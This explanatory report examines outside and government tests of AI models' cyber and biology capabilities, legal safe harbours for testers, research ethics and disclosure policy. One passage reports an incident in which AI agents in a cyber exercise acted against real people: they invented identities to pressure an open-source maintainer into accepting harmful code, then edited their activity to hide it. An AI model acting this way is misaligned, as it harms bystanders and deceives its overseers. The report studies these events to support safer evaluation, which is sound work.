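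A second apparent disagreement concerns refusals. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, but CAISI found that it refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests. The wording of the requests may explain the difference. Each of CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop an attack but had no openly malicious framing, it refused none. If SaferAI's cyber tasks were also neutrally worded, the two sets of cyber results are consistent. Tech Against Terrorism found a similar effect when it changed the stated purpose of its questions.

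GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. An official biology result can therefore measure a model's willingness to answer, and readers may learn less about the model's knowledge from it than from a volunteer's multiple-choice test.

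Official scores also vary with the setup. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and a joint British and American assessment two weeks later gave it 24 per cent. A difference of two or three points between an outsider's score and an official one therefore does not suggest that either tester made a mistake.

### The two tests of Kimi models

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot opened the model to users and four days before the company released the weights. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish all 32 steps.

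These averages are better for ranking the models than for measuring how much they differ. TechInformed explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench, scoring 32.2 per cent compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

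An outside test of Kimi K3 supports the official one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. K3 recovered better from failed approaches and kept track of what it had already done. But when Irregular had it look for new flaws, it didn't get as far as demonstrating a real effect on security. The institutes and Irregular used different tasks, and both found K3 better than earlier open-weight models but unable to complete the hardest kind of work.

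By December, that no longer described the best open-weight model well. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5, from June, represents the best closed-model performance at that time, so the gap between open-weight and closed models was again about four or five months.

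*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest of the three ranges in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each successful attack cost about $42.

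Ten attempts per model are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. Its true success rate on the easiest range could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and that of Mythos 5 from about 3 to 56 per cent. AISI's word, "comparably", is about as strong a claim as these results support. The ranges also had no human defenders, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

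### How quickly the estimates aged

| Published | Tester | Finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking was weaker at cyber tasks than GPT-5 and Opus 4 | By June, GLM-5.2 was similar to the much newer Opus 4.6 |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when released | Kimi K3 came out eight days later and did better on cyber tests |
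| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber | In December, AISI found that the gap had broadly held |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 was far below the leading American models | By December, K3.1 Pro was comparable to a leading model from June |

Statements about particular models went out of date fastest. CAISI took about five weeks to publish its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, and GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks for only a month. The estimate of the gap in months has lasted longer because both kinds of model have been improving. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the general gap at less than a year and said it had shortened over time. AISI's figures are consistent with this, though the latest figure is based on one open-weight model.

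Even if open-weight models stay equally far behind closed ones, dangerous abilities still reach the public. No model had finished the cyber range The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by late July anyone could download K3, which finished the same range once in ten attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models in 2027 will have the abilities of the best closed models of December 2026, as Martin reports.

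The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore more useful than the ranking for deciding how to prepare, because it gives defenders a rough date by which to expect an ability they have seen in a closed model to be freely available. However, AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. Open-weight models did repeat them within about half a year, but that is only one case.

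### What each kind of tester does best

Governments have a clear advantage in tests that need purpose-built networks and specialist staff. They can also check their setup more thoroughly. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its configuration. Agarwal had to use hosted copies of K3 and couldn't fully separate the model's behaviour from the host's.

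Official testers cover few models, and often only one subject. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its July study because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. The study's results don't apply to biology or chemistry, and the joint assessment of K3 was also limited to cyber. Large non-profits also have gaps in coverage. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* pointed out that METR had last evaluated a Chinese model in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 using an older method.

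Outside testers can cover some of the models and risks that official tests miss. Tech Against Terrorism's second round covered more than 130 models, and Agarwal's audit included biology questions and tests of honesty and blackmail that the official assessment of K3 left out. A small or specialised model may never get an official test because it may never be a candidate for the most capable model, but it can still give someone dangerous help.

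Outsiders are often faster than governments, but not always. Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 about two weeks before CAISI finished. With K3, the institutes published about two and a half weeks before Agarwal by running a small set of tests and calling the results preliminary. Outsiders can't count on publishing first about the few models that governments consider most important.

### Checking a company's claims without access to the model

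Outsiders can also check claims about a model they can't test. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but gave access only to selected organisations. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used public evidence to examine the dispute.

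Epoch AI, a research group, began by separating the ability to find a flaw from the ability to write an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic had mentioned the two together. An attacker needs both, but a model might improve greatly at one and only slightly at the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to models' progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than a model on that line would have. The 90 per cent interval was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even its lower end supports Anthropic's claim of an unusual advance. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

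Epoch AI also worked out why people had disagreed. The sceptics had often read the scores correctly, but some comparisons used the earlier and weaker of two versions of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. If organisations searched 3.6 times as much code with a model no better than the last one, they might well find 3.6 times as many flaws, enough to match the May total.

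Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in writing exploits was real but the size of the advance in finding flaws was uncertain.

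This is a better answer than either side had given, and Epoch AI reached it without running Mythos Preview. But many of the scores came from AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Epoch AI had to read some of them off published graphs. It also had to leave out one AISI result because the institute hadn't published an average. A reviewer who relies on other people's measurements can catch a bad comparison or an overstated conclusion, but would probably miss a mistake in the original tests.

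### Have outside tests changed a release or a policy?

There is little public evidence that outside tests of dangerous capabilities have changed a decision to release a model. METR's recommendations improved OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, but nobody has shown that the review affected OpenAI's decision to release the model. The institutes' assessment of K3, which made no recommendation about release, came out four days before the planned release of the model's weights, and Moonshot kept to its schedule.

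Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 looks like a better example of outside results influencing a developer, because it followed critical results for GLM-5.2 from SaferAI and CAISI. However, Z.ai attributed the delay to its own findings about the new model. Outside criticism may have made the company more cautious, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The clearest case of a developer reversing a decision after outsiders reported findings is still OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update, which had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

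There is just as little evidence on policy. SaferAI's results gave governments a reason to include open-weight models in safety reviews, but The Next Web reported in the same article that the American voluntary review apparently left those models out. AISI published its estimate of the gap after Britain's cyber agency had advised organisations to strengthen their defences, and presented the estimate as support for that advice.

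Influence of this kind is hard to observe. A company may fix a problem without crediting the person who reported it, and an official may read a volunteer's audit and never cite it. The lack of documented cases therefore doesn't show that outside tests have no effect. Developers could make the effect easier to judge by publishing, with each release, which outside findings they considered and what they changed as a result. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected three of the urgent ones.

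## What limits outside testers, and what do they owe to others?

METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss at the company's invitation and under a written agreement. Most outside testers have neither, and when they use a closed model, they accept the same terms as any other customer. Those terms often forbid the requests needed to test for dangerous capabilities.

### Why misuse detection catches honest testers

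A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, including many things that are legal. Under the terms of service, the contract every user accepts, the company can close the account of anyone who breaks that policy, or take legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the research that had exposed the systems' weaknesses.

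Companies enforce their policies partly with software that looks for signs of misuse. The software can examine what a user wrote but not why. Suppose 100 honest testers and ten would-be attackers send similar questions about viruses, and the software flags 90 per cent of each group. It will flag 90 testers and nine attackers, so ten in every eleven flagged accounts will belong to testers. Adjusting the sensitivity won't help much, because the two groups' questions look alike. To tell the groups apart, the company needs other information, such as who the users are and what they plan to do with the answers.

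Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They said that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their one public example is an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney's model plagiarised existing images. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

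This evidence shows that suspensions happen but not how often. Longpre and colleagues drew on their own and their colleagues' experience, which they note leaves out anyone who decided that testing was too risky. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. They describe some effects that are less visible than a suspension. Researchers might study a milder problem than the one that worried them, or share a finding only with close contacts.

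In a more recent case, from the Kimi K3 audit, Agarwal used an OpenAI key, the code that identifies a customer's requests, for work on the WMDP biology questions on 6 August 2026. Two days later Agarwal used it to grade answers to another test, and it stopped working within about an hour and a half of its last successful use. By Agarwal's account, OpenAI revoked the key for "prohibitive biological use" (presumably "prohibited"). Agarwal searched the logs and found no answers that OpenAI had blocked or cut short for that reason, so the loss of the key was the first sign of trouble.

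Agarwal, the only source for this case, doesn't reproduce OpenAI's message in the audit or state whether a person or a program made the decision. The timing is consistent with Agarwal's conclusion that misuse classifiers flag the measurement of dangerous knowledge as well as its misuse. If that is right, the questions were flagged even though Li and colleagues had removed sensitive material from them so that anyone could use them.

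### Why open weights solve only part of the problem

Many researchers in 2024 chose to test Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines and didn't risk losing an account. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also has open weights, but it is so large that Agarwal rented access to hosted copies. The audit also used closed models as graders and comparisons, so Agarwal needed working accounts with two American companies.

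Grading may put a tester's account at more risk than ordinary testing, because the grading model has to receive both the dangerous question and the tested model's answer. A tester can avoid this by grading with an open-weight model, after checking its decisions against a person's. Comparisons with closed models are harder to replace, because an estimate of marginal risk has to take those models into account, and measuring what GPT-4o provides requires using GPT-4o. A tester who loses an account halfway through may have to publish without the comparison needed to put the results in perspective.

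Open weights also come with a licence. Llama 2's licence, for example, ends users' right to the model if they use its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property. A tester who keeps using the model after that may be breaking the licence.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In 2024, some companies offered testers some protection, but it mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and excluded attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Longpre and colleagues found that none of the seven developers they examined comprehensively protected outside research, as summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

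Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments to people who test in good faith. They adapted their definition of good faith from one the US Department of Justice uses for security research. The tester must be trying to find or fix a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote safety.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten to sue such testers. It would waive the terms that forbid their research and treat the research as authorised under American computer-crime law. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

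Longpre and colleagues also proposed a technical safe harbour, because a company that promises not to sue testers can still suspend their accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts and would restore any it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the findings might hurt its interests.

The technical half could work in two ways. A university or non-profit could vet testers in advance, let them use its own access to the model, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar intermediary for researchers who wanted data on users of Meta's social networks. Alternatively, testers could use ordinary accounts and appeal if the company suspended them, ideally with an independent reviewer involved.

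In return, testers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid invading privacy, destroying data or disrupting the service
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition in the legal half of their proposal to be that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves, so either could have withdrawn its protection from a tester whose findings embarrassed it. Under the proposal, testers could defend their conduct by pointing to published rules, in court if necessary.

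Longpre and colleagues argue that an attacker would gain nothing by posing as a researcher to claim protection. Protection would depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves, and anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose it. Other scholars had already made this argument about research on social media.

This reply works well for lawsuits, since courts examine conduct afterwards, but less well for accounts. If an attacker gets a dangerous answer while posing as a tester, a later ruling cannot take it back. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling testers from attackers is the main difficulty with the technical half. Vetting testers in advance handles this better than appeals do, but it favours people who belong to institutions. A sole author like Agarwal might struggle to find a university to vouch for the work. A company could reasonably require vetting for detailed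 questions about biological weapons and rely on appeals for most other subjects.

### What became of the proposal

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about what was covered. In March 2024 an open letter called on AI companies to adopt the proposal. In June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case for it to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

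Researchers also sought a change in American copyright rules. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and Longpre and colleagues feared companies could use it against people who test AI models. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. One request was for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

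Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she thought the subject important but traced the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms, not to section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, had taken a different view. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) states that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official stresses that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

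Perlmutter had a point about the practical problem, because an exemption would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit but would not have restored any suspended accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

The proposal has had more success with HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes for other organisations. In January 2026 it announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that do so promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support testers if someone else brings a claim. They can't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith. These conditions closely match the legal half of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, but they don't include an explicit promise to keep accounts open.

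It is unclear who has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence among its customers, but doesn't name any organisation that has signed up to the new safe harbour. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, by default in every new programme, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Customers that opt in get a badge on their programme's page, so testers can check before starting.

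CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects applicants for its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which takes some members only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows testers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists, and asks them to coordinate with the company on when to publish. The limit on testing suits capability tests less well than flaws such as an unlocked database, because one successful attempt proves such a flaw, while measuring how much a model knows may take a thousand questions.

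### The legal risk that remains

A company can waive only its own claims, so it cannot promise testers that prosecutors will not bring charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows civil lawsuits and criminal charges over unauthorised access to a computer, and some deliberate breaches of section 1201 for profit are also crimes. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's wording doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, a test of whether a model will explain a dangerous technique may not involve a security flaw in the usual sense.

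Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from older fields, such as computer security and research on social media. In their one example involving AI, OpenAI responded to a copyright suit from the New York Times by arguing that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The newspaper was not a safety tester, but the argument suggests how a company might describe unwelcome testing.

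Testers also risk breaking laws on dangerous information, whether a model is open-weight or closed. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, even if the person holding it plans no such act. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act gives academic research and journalism as examples. A saved log of a model's answers about weapons could count as such a record. A university researcher would have an obvious defence, but a volunteer might have to persuade a court that testing a model at home was a reasonable excuse.

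The US federal law on sharing instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction, section 842(p) of Title 18, is narrower. It applies to people who intend the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or who know that the recipient intends to use it for one. An honest tester would not meet either condition. But testers often work with people in other countries, and a shared folder of results can be lawful for one collaborator and legally risky for another. Anyone planning to keep detailed answers about weapons should get legal advice before the test begins.

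### What testers owe to bystanders and participants

Safe harbours protect testers, but a test can harm other people. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computing research, applies to independent researchers as well as those at universities and companies. Traditional research ethics concentrates on the people being studied. Dittrich and colleagues ask researchers to consider anyone their work might harm, since a computing experiment can affect people who don't know it exists.

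They set out four principles:

| Principle | What it means for a tester |
|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get participants' informed consent, and consider people who never agreed to take part |
| Beneficence | Reduce likely harm, weigh the rest against the benefits, and prepare for accidents |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of the research fairly |
| Respect for law and public interest | Find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about methods, and answer for the results |

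No one enforces these principles. The privacy group EPIC (2012) criticised them for that reason and urged the US Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the guidelines, to follow federal privacy law instead. Universities have ethics boards that can stop a study, but a volunteer working alone usually has no such oversight.

Tests can affect bystanders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in July in which seven models attempted a challenge on a simulated network, in a total of 122 runs. AISI had given the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

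The worst incident involved an open-source project, into which one agent tried to slip harmful code. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left accounts and instructions online, which later agents in the same exercise found and used.

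The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The ten runs aren't a reliable guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some runs influenced later ones. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, though this made no difference to the maintainer.

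The first principle, respect for persons, applies most directly to the people those agents contacted, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. It also applies to volunteers in uplift studies. Informed consent requires that volunteers understand the risks and feel free to refuse or withdraw. Someone who plays a terrorist for an afternoon, as participants did in the 2023 hackathon, leaves a chat log that would look alarming out of context. The organiser should tell participants who will see the log and when it will be deleted, and should provide accounts so that they don't risk their own. Reusing the log in another study requires new consent.

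Containment is part of the principle of beneficence. Dittrich and colleagues give the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software to study how criminals control it. The software may infect someone else's computer despite several layers of protection. They don't conclude that such work is always wrong, because refusing every risk would prevent useful research, but they expect researchers to plan for the worst case and have a list of people to notify.

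AISI's response was much better than its preparation. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified the users the agents had contacted. But the agents began misbehaving on 25 July, and AISI didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It has since promised to add one, restrict internet access, and check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route.

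Justice is often the hardest of the four principles to apply to a test of this kind. AISI's exercise benefits governments, developers and the public, but the burden fell on open-source maintainers, many of them unpaid, only because an agent could reach their projects. Dittrich and colleagues warn against choosing research subjects for convenience, and a tester who lets an agent choose its own targets allows this in practice.

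Dittrich and colleagues also include contracts and acceptable-use policies among the rules that researchers should identify and respect. If such a rule conflicts with the public interest, a researcher who breaks it needs an ethical justification and must accept the consequences. A tester could argue that exposing a serious danger justifies breaking a developer's terms. Breaking the terms of an uninvolved company, as AISI's agents did with GitHub's, would be much harder to justify. A safe harbour wouldn't help there either. HackerOne's framework, for example, covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls.

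### What a tester with fewer resources should not attempt

AISI had a security team, specialists to read the logs and a direct line to GitHub, but its agents still acted against outsiders for about three days before anyone noticed. A person working alone should therefore not give a hacking task to an agent that can reach the open internet.

This applies especially to open-weight models. AISI had to arrange for the developers' filters to be off, but a downloaded model has no provider filter. Anyone who connects one to the internet and tells it to break into a network recreates the main conditions of AISI's exercise. The downloaded model may not share Mythos 5's tendency to go beyond the task, but testers should not use a live network to find out.

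A few trial runs wouldn't make the test safe. Suppose an agent goes out of bounds in 8 per cent of runs, roughly the overall rate at AISI, and that the runs are independent. The agent would stay in bounds in all five of five trial runs about two-thirds of the time. The tester might then relax the precautions just before a longer series of runs, in which trouble is more likely.

Running the whole exercise on a machine with no outside connection is safer. AISI allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools, but a tester can install the tools agents are likely to need beforehand. Some agents will do worse without the internet, so the result may understate their ability, and the tester should say so when publishing. The tester should also solve the task by hand first, wipe the machine between runs so that agents can't leave each other messages, and stay nearby to stop a run that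 goes wrong.

Some other work is also unsuitable for a small team. Testers should not point an agent at real websites or other people's systems without the owners' permission. They should not check a model's answers about weapons by trying them in a laboratory. Even a trial with harmless substitutes, like Active Site's, needs a proper laboratory and trained staff. Paper-based uplift studies are cheaper, but someone qualified should review the tasks first, because a badly chosen task could teach participants something dangerous.

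Small teams can still run multiple-choice tests, measure refusals, and give models hacking puzzles on an isolated machine. They can also check other people's results without putting bystanders at risk, as Epoch AI did with the claims about Mythos Preview.

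## Should demonstrations of dangerous capabilities be published?

A tester who finds a dangerous ability in a model has to decide what to disclose and to whom. The tester can publish a test score without the questions, describe a weakness without showing how to exploit it, or send the details to a company or government and give the public only a summary. The strength of the arguments for and against publication differs for each option.

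### The case for publishing

Whether companies should release the weights of capable models is partly a political question, and voters and legislators can't judge the risk without knowing what the models can do. If only developers and governments hold the evidence, they control how everyone else understands the risk. Neither is neutral, since a developer has a product to sell and an intelligence agency may prefer using a weakness against other countries to getting it fixed. Even Bostrom (2011), a philosopher who catalogues the harms of true information in *Information Hazards*, accepts that limits on information have often served special interests.

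A private report helps only if the company acts on it. As long as nobody else knows about a flaw, customers can't demand a fix, and the company loses little by doing nothing.

Publication also warns people whom the tester could never contact individually. A hospital that learns what the latest open-weight models can do to a network like its own can strengthen the network before anyone attacks it. Attackers may learn of the danger even if the tester stays silent, because other people may make the same discovery. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had worked separately, though they didn't reveal whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they pointed out that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

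Outsiders can check evidence only if they can see it. Readers could find the mistakes in Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 because Agarwal had published so much of it. Epoch AI could resolve the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview because other testers had published their scores.

### The case for withholding

A detailed demonstration can double as a set of instructions. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, a risk that comes from spreading specific data such as the blueprint of a weapon. Two other hazards on Bostrom's list are easier to overlook:

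- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without the details. A skilled person may need only to learn that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, and can then work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, most of them useless, and an expert who names the most promising one has done the searching for them.

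A tester who publishes a model's full answers about a weapon creates a data hazard, and even announcing only that the model gave a complete answer may create an idea hazard. A table of refusal rates by type of weapon, such as Tech Against Terrorism's, contains no instructions, but it can show readers the types of weapon for which models refuse least often.

The attention hazard weakens a common argument for publication, that everything in the report was already on the internet. Bostrom adds that the better people working on defence become at identifying society's worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

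Trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A tester who announces a discovery too dangerous to describe may likewise prompt other people to look for it.

The last argument for withholding is that publication is irreversible, while a tester who withholds a result can still publish it later. This favours waiting when the tester is unsure and expects to learn more soon. The argument is weaker when attackers may already have the information, because defenders can't recover the time they lose while the tester waits.

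Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so much larger. Someone who is still worried can often take a milder step than suppressing a finding, such as not producing the dangerous information in the first place. Testers can often do this by asking a model about harmless substitutes. Bostrom also suggests that the best reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard, because researchers who make exceptions whenever the truth is inconvenient may weaken the norm of reporting it.

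### Full and coordinated disclosure

Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century about whether to tell the public that a lock was easy to pick. Computer-security researchers have had the same argument about software and have developed two main policies.

Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes everything about a flaw as early as possible. Supporters want potential victims to know as much about the flaw as attackers do, and customers to be able to press a slow company to fix it. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security.

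Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes the details later. Supporters argue that most users can do nothing with a description of a flaw until a fix exists, while even unskilled attackers may be able to use it at once. To stop companies from stalling, many researchers set a deadline, usually 90 or 120 days, after which they publish even if the company hasn't acted. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline can shrink to seven days.

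Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, five attackers already know about it, and publication would raise the number of attackers who know to 20. A crude measure of exposure is the number of attackers who know about the flaw multiplied by the number of computers still at risk.

| Choice | Attackers who know | Computers at risk | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes or fixes the flaw | 5 | 1,000,000 | 5 million |
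| Publication before a fix exists | 20 | 1,000,000 | 20 million |
| Publication after 95% of computers have the fix | 20 | 50,000 | 1 million |

Publication quadruples the number of attackers, from 5 to 20, so it lowers exposure only if it comes with a fix that reaches more than three-quarters of the computers. If 18 of the 20 attackers already knew about the flaw, publishing before a fix would raise exposure by only a ninth, and owners could at least switch the program off. Full disclosure makes the most sense in that situation.

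A company could also release the fix without ever explaining it. That would reduce the exposure further, to 250,000, if just as many people installed the fix. But administrators who don't know what a fix is for can't tell how urgently they need it, and other programmers can't learn from the mistake.

### Who can fix a dangerous ability?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the flaw within a few months. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing the policy without checking that assumption. In software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

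The developer of an open-weight model can't do anything comparable for the copies that people have already downloaded, however long a tester waits.

However, someone other than the model's developer can sometimes fix the problem. If a model can break into a particular program, the program's maker can repair the flaw, which stops that attack for every copy of the model, including copies that can't be withdrawn. Testers who find such an ability should therefore report the flaw to the program's maker, and coordinated disclosure can work much as it does for other software flaws.

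Biology is harder because researchers can't patch the human body. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine. Publishing a weakness that defenders can do little about mainly helps attackers. The argument for publication would be stronger if researchers could develop a treatment in a reasonable time.

Some fixes exist but are too expensive or unwelcome for people to adopt. In 2003, a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to get rid of master keys, which hotels and offices find useful. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody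 wants to give up.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are somewhere in between. Newer encryption standards that rely on different mathematics fix the problem, but installing them everywhere takes years. A US executive order of June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. If they had followed the usual 90-day deadline, they would have published their methods long before most organisations could protect themselves.

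### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more general way to decide whether to publish. They first consider how much publication helps attackers, which depends on whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it.

Publication helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Suppose 100 people would misuse a finding. Five could work it out themselves, so they gain nothing from its publication, and another 80 couldn't follow a technical paper. Publication helps the remaining 15. But if the tester also releases a program that automates the method, perhaps 50 of the 80 can use it too, and the number who gain rises from 15 to 65. A decision to publish a finding therefore doesn't settle whether to publish the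 code.

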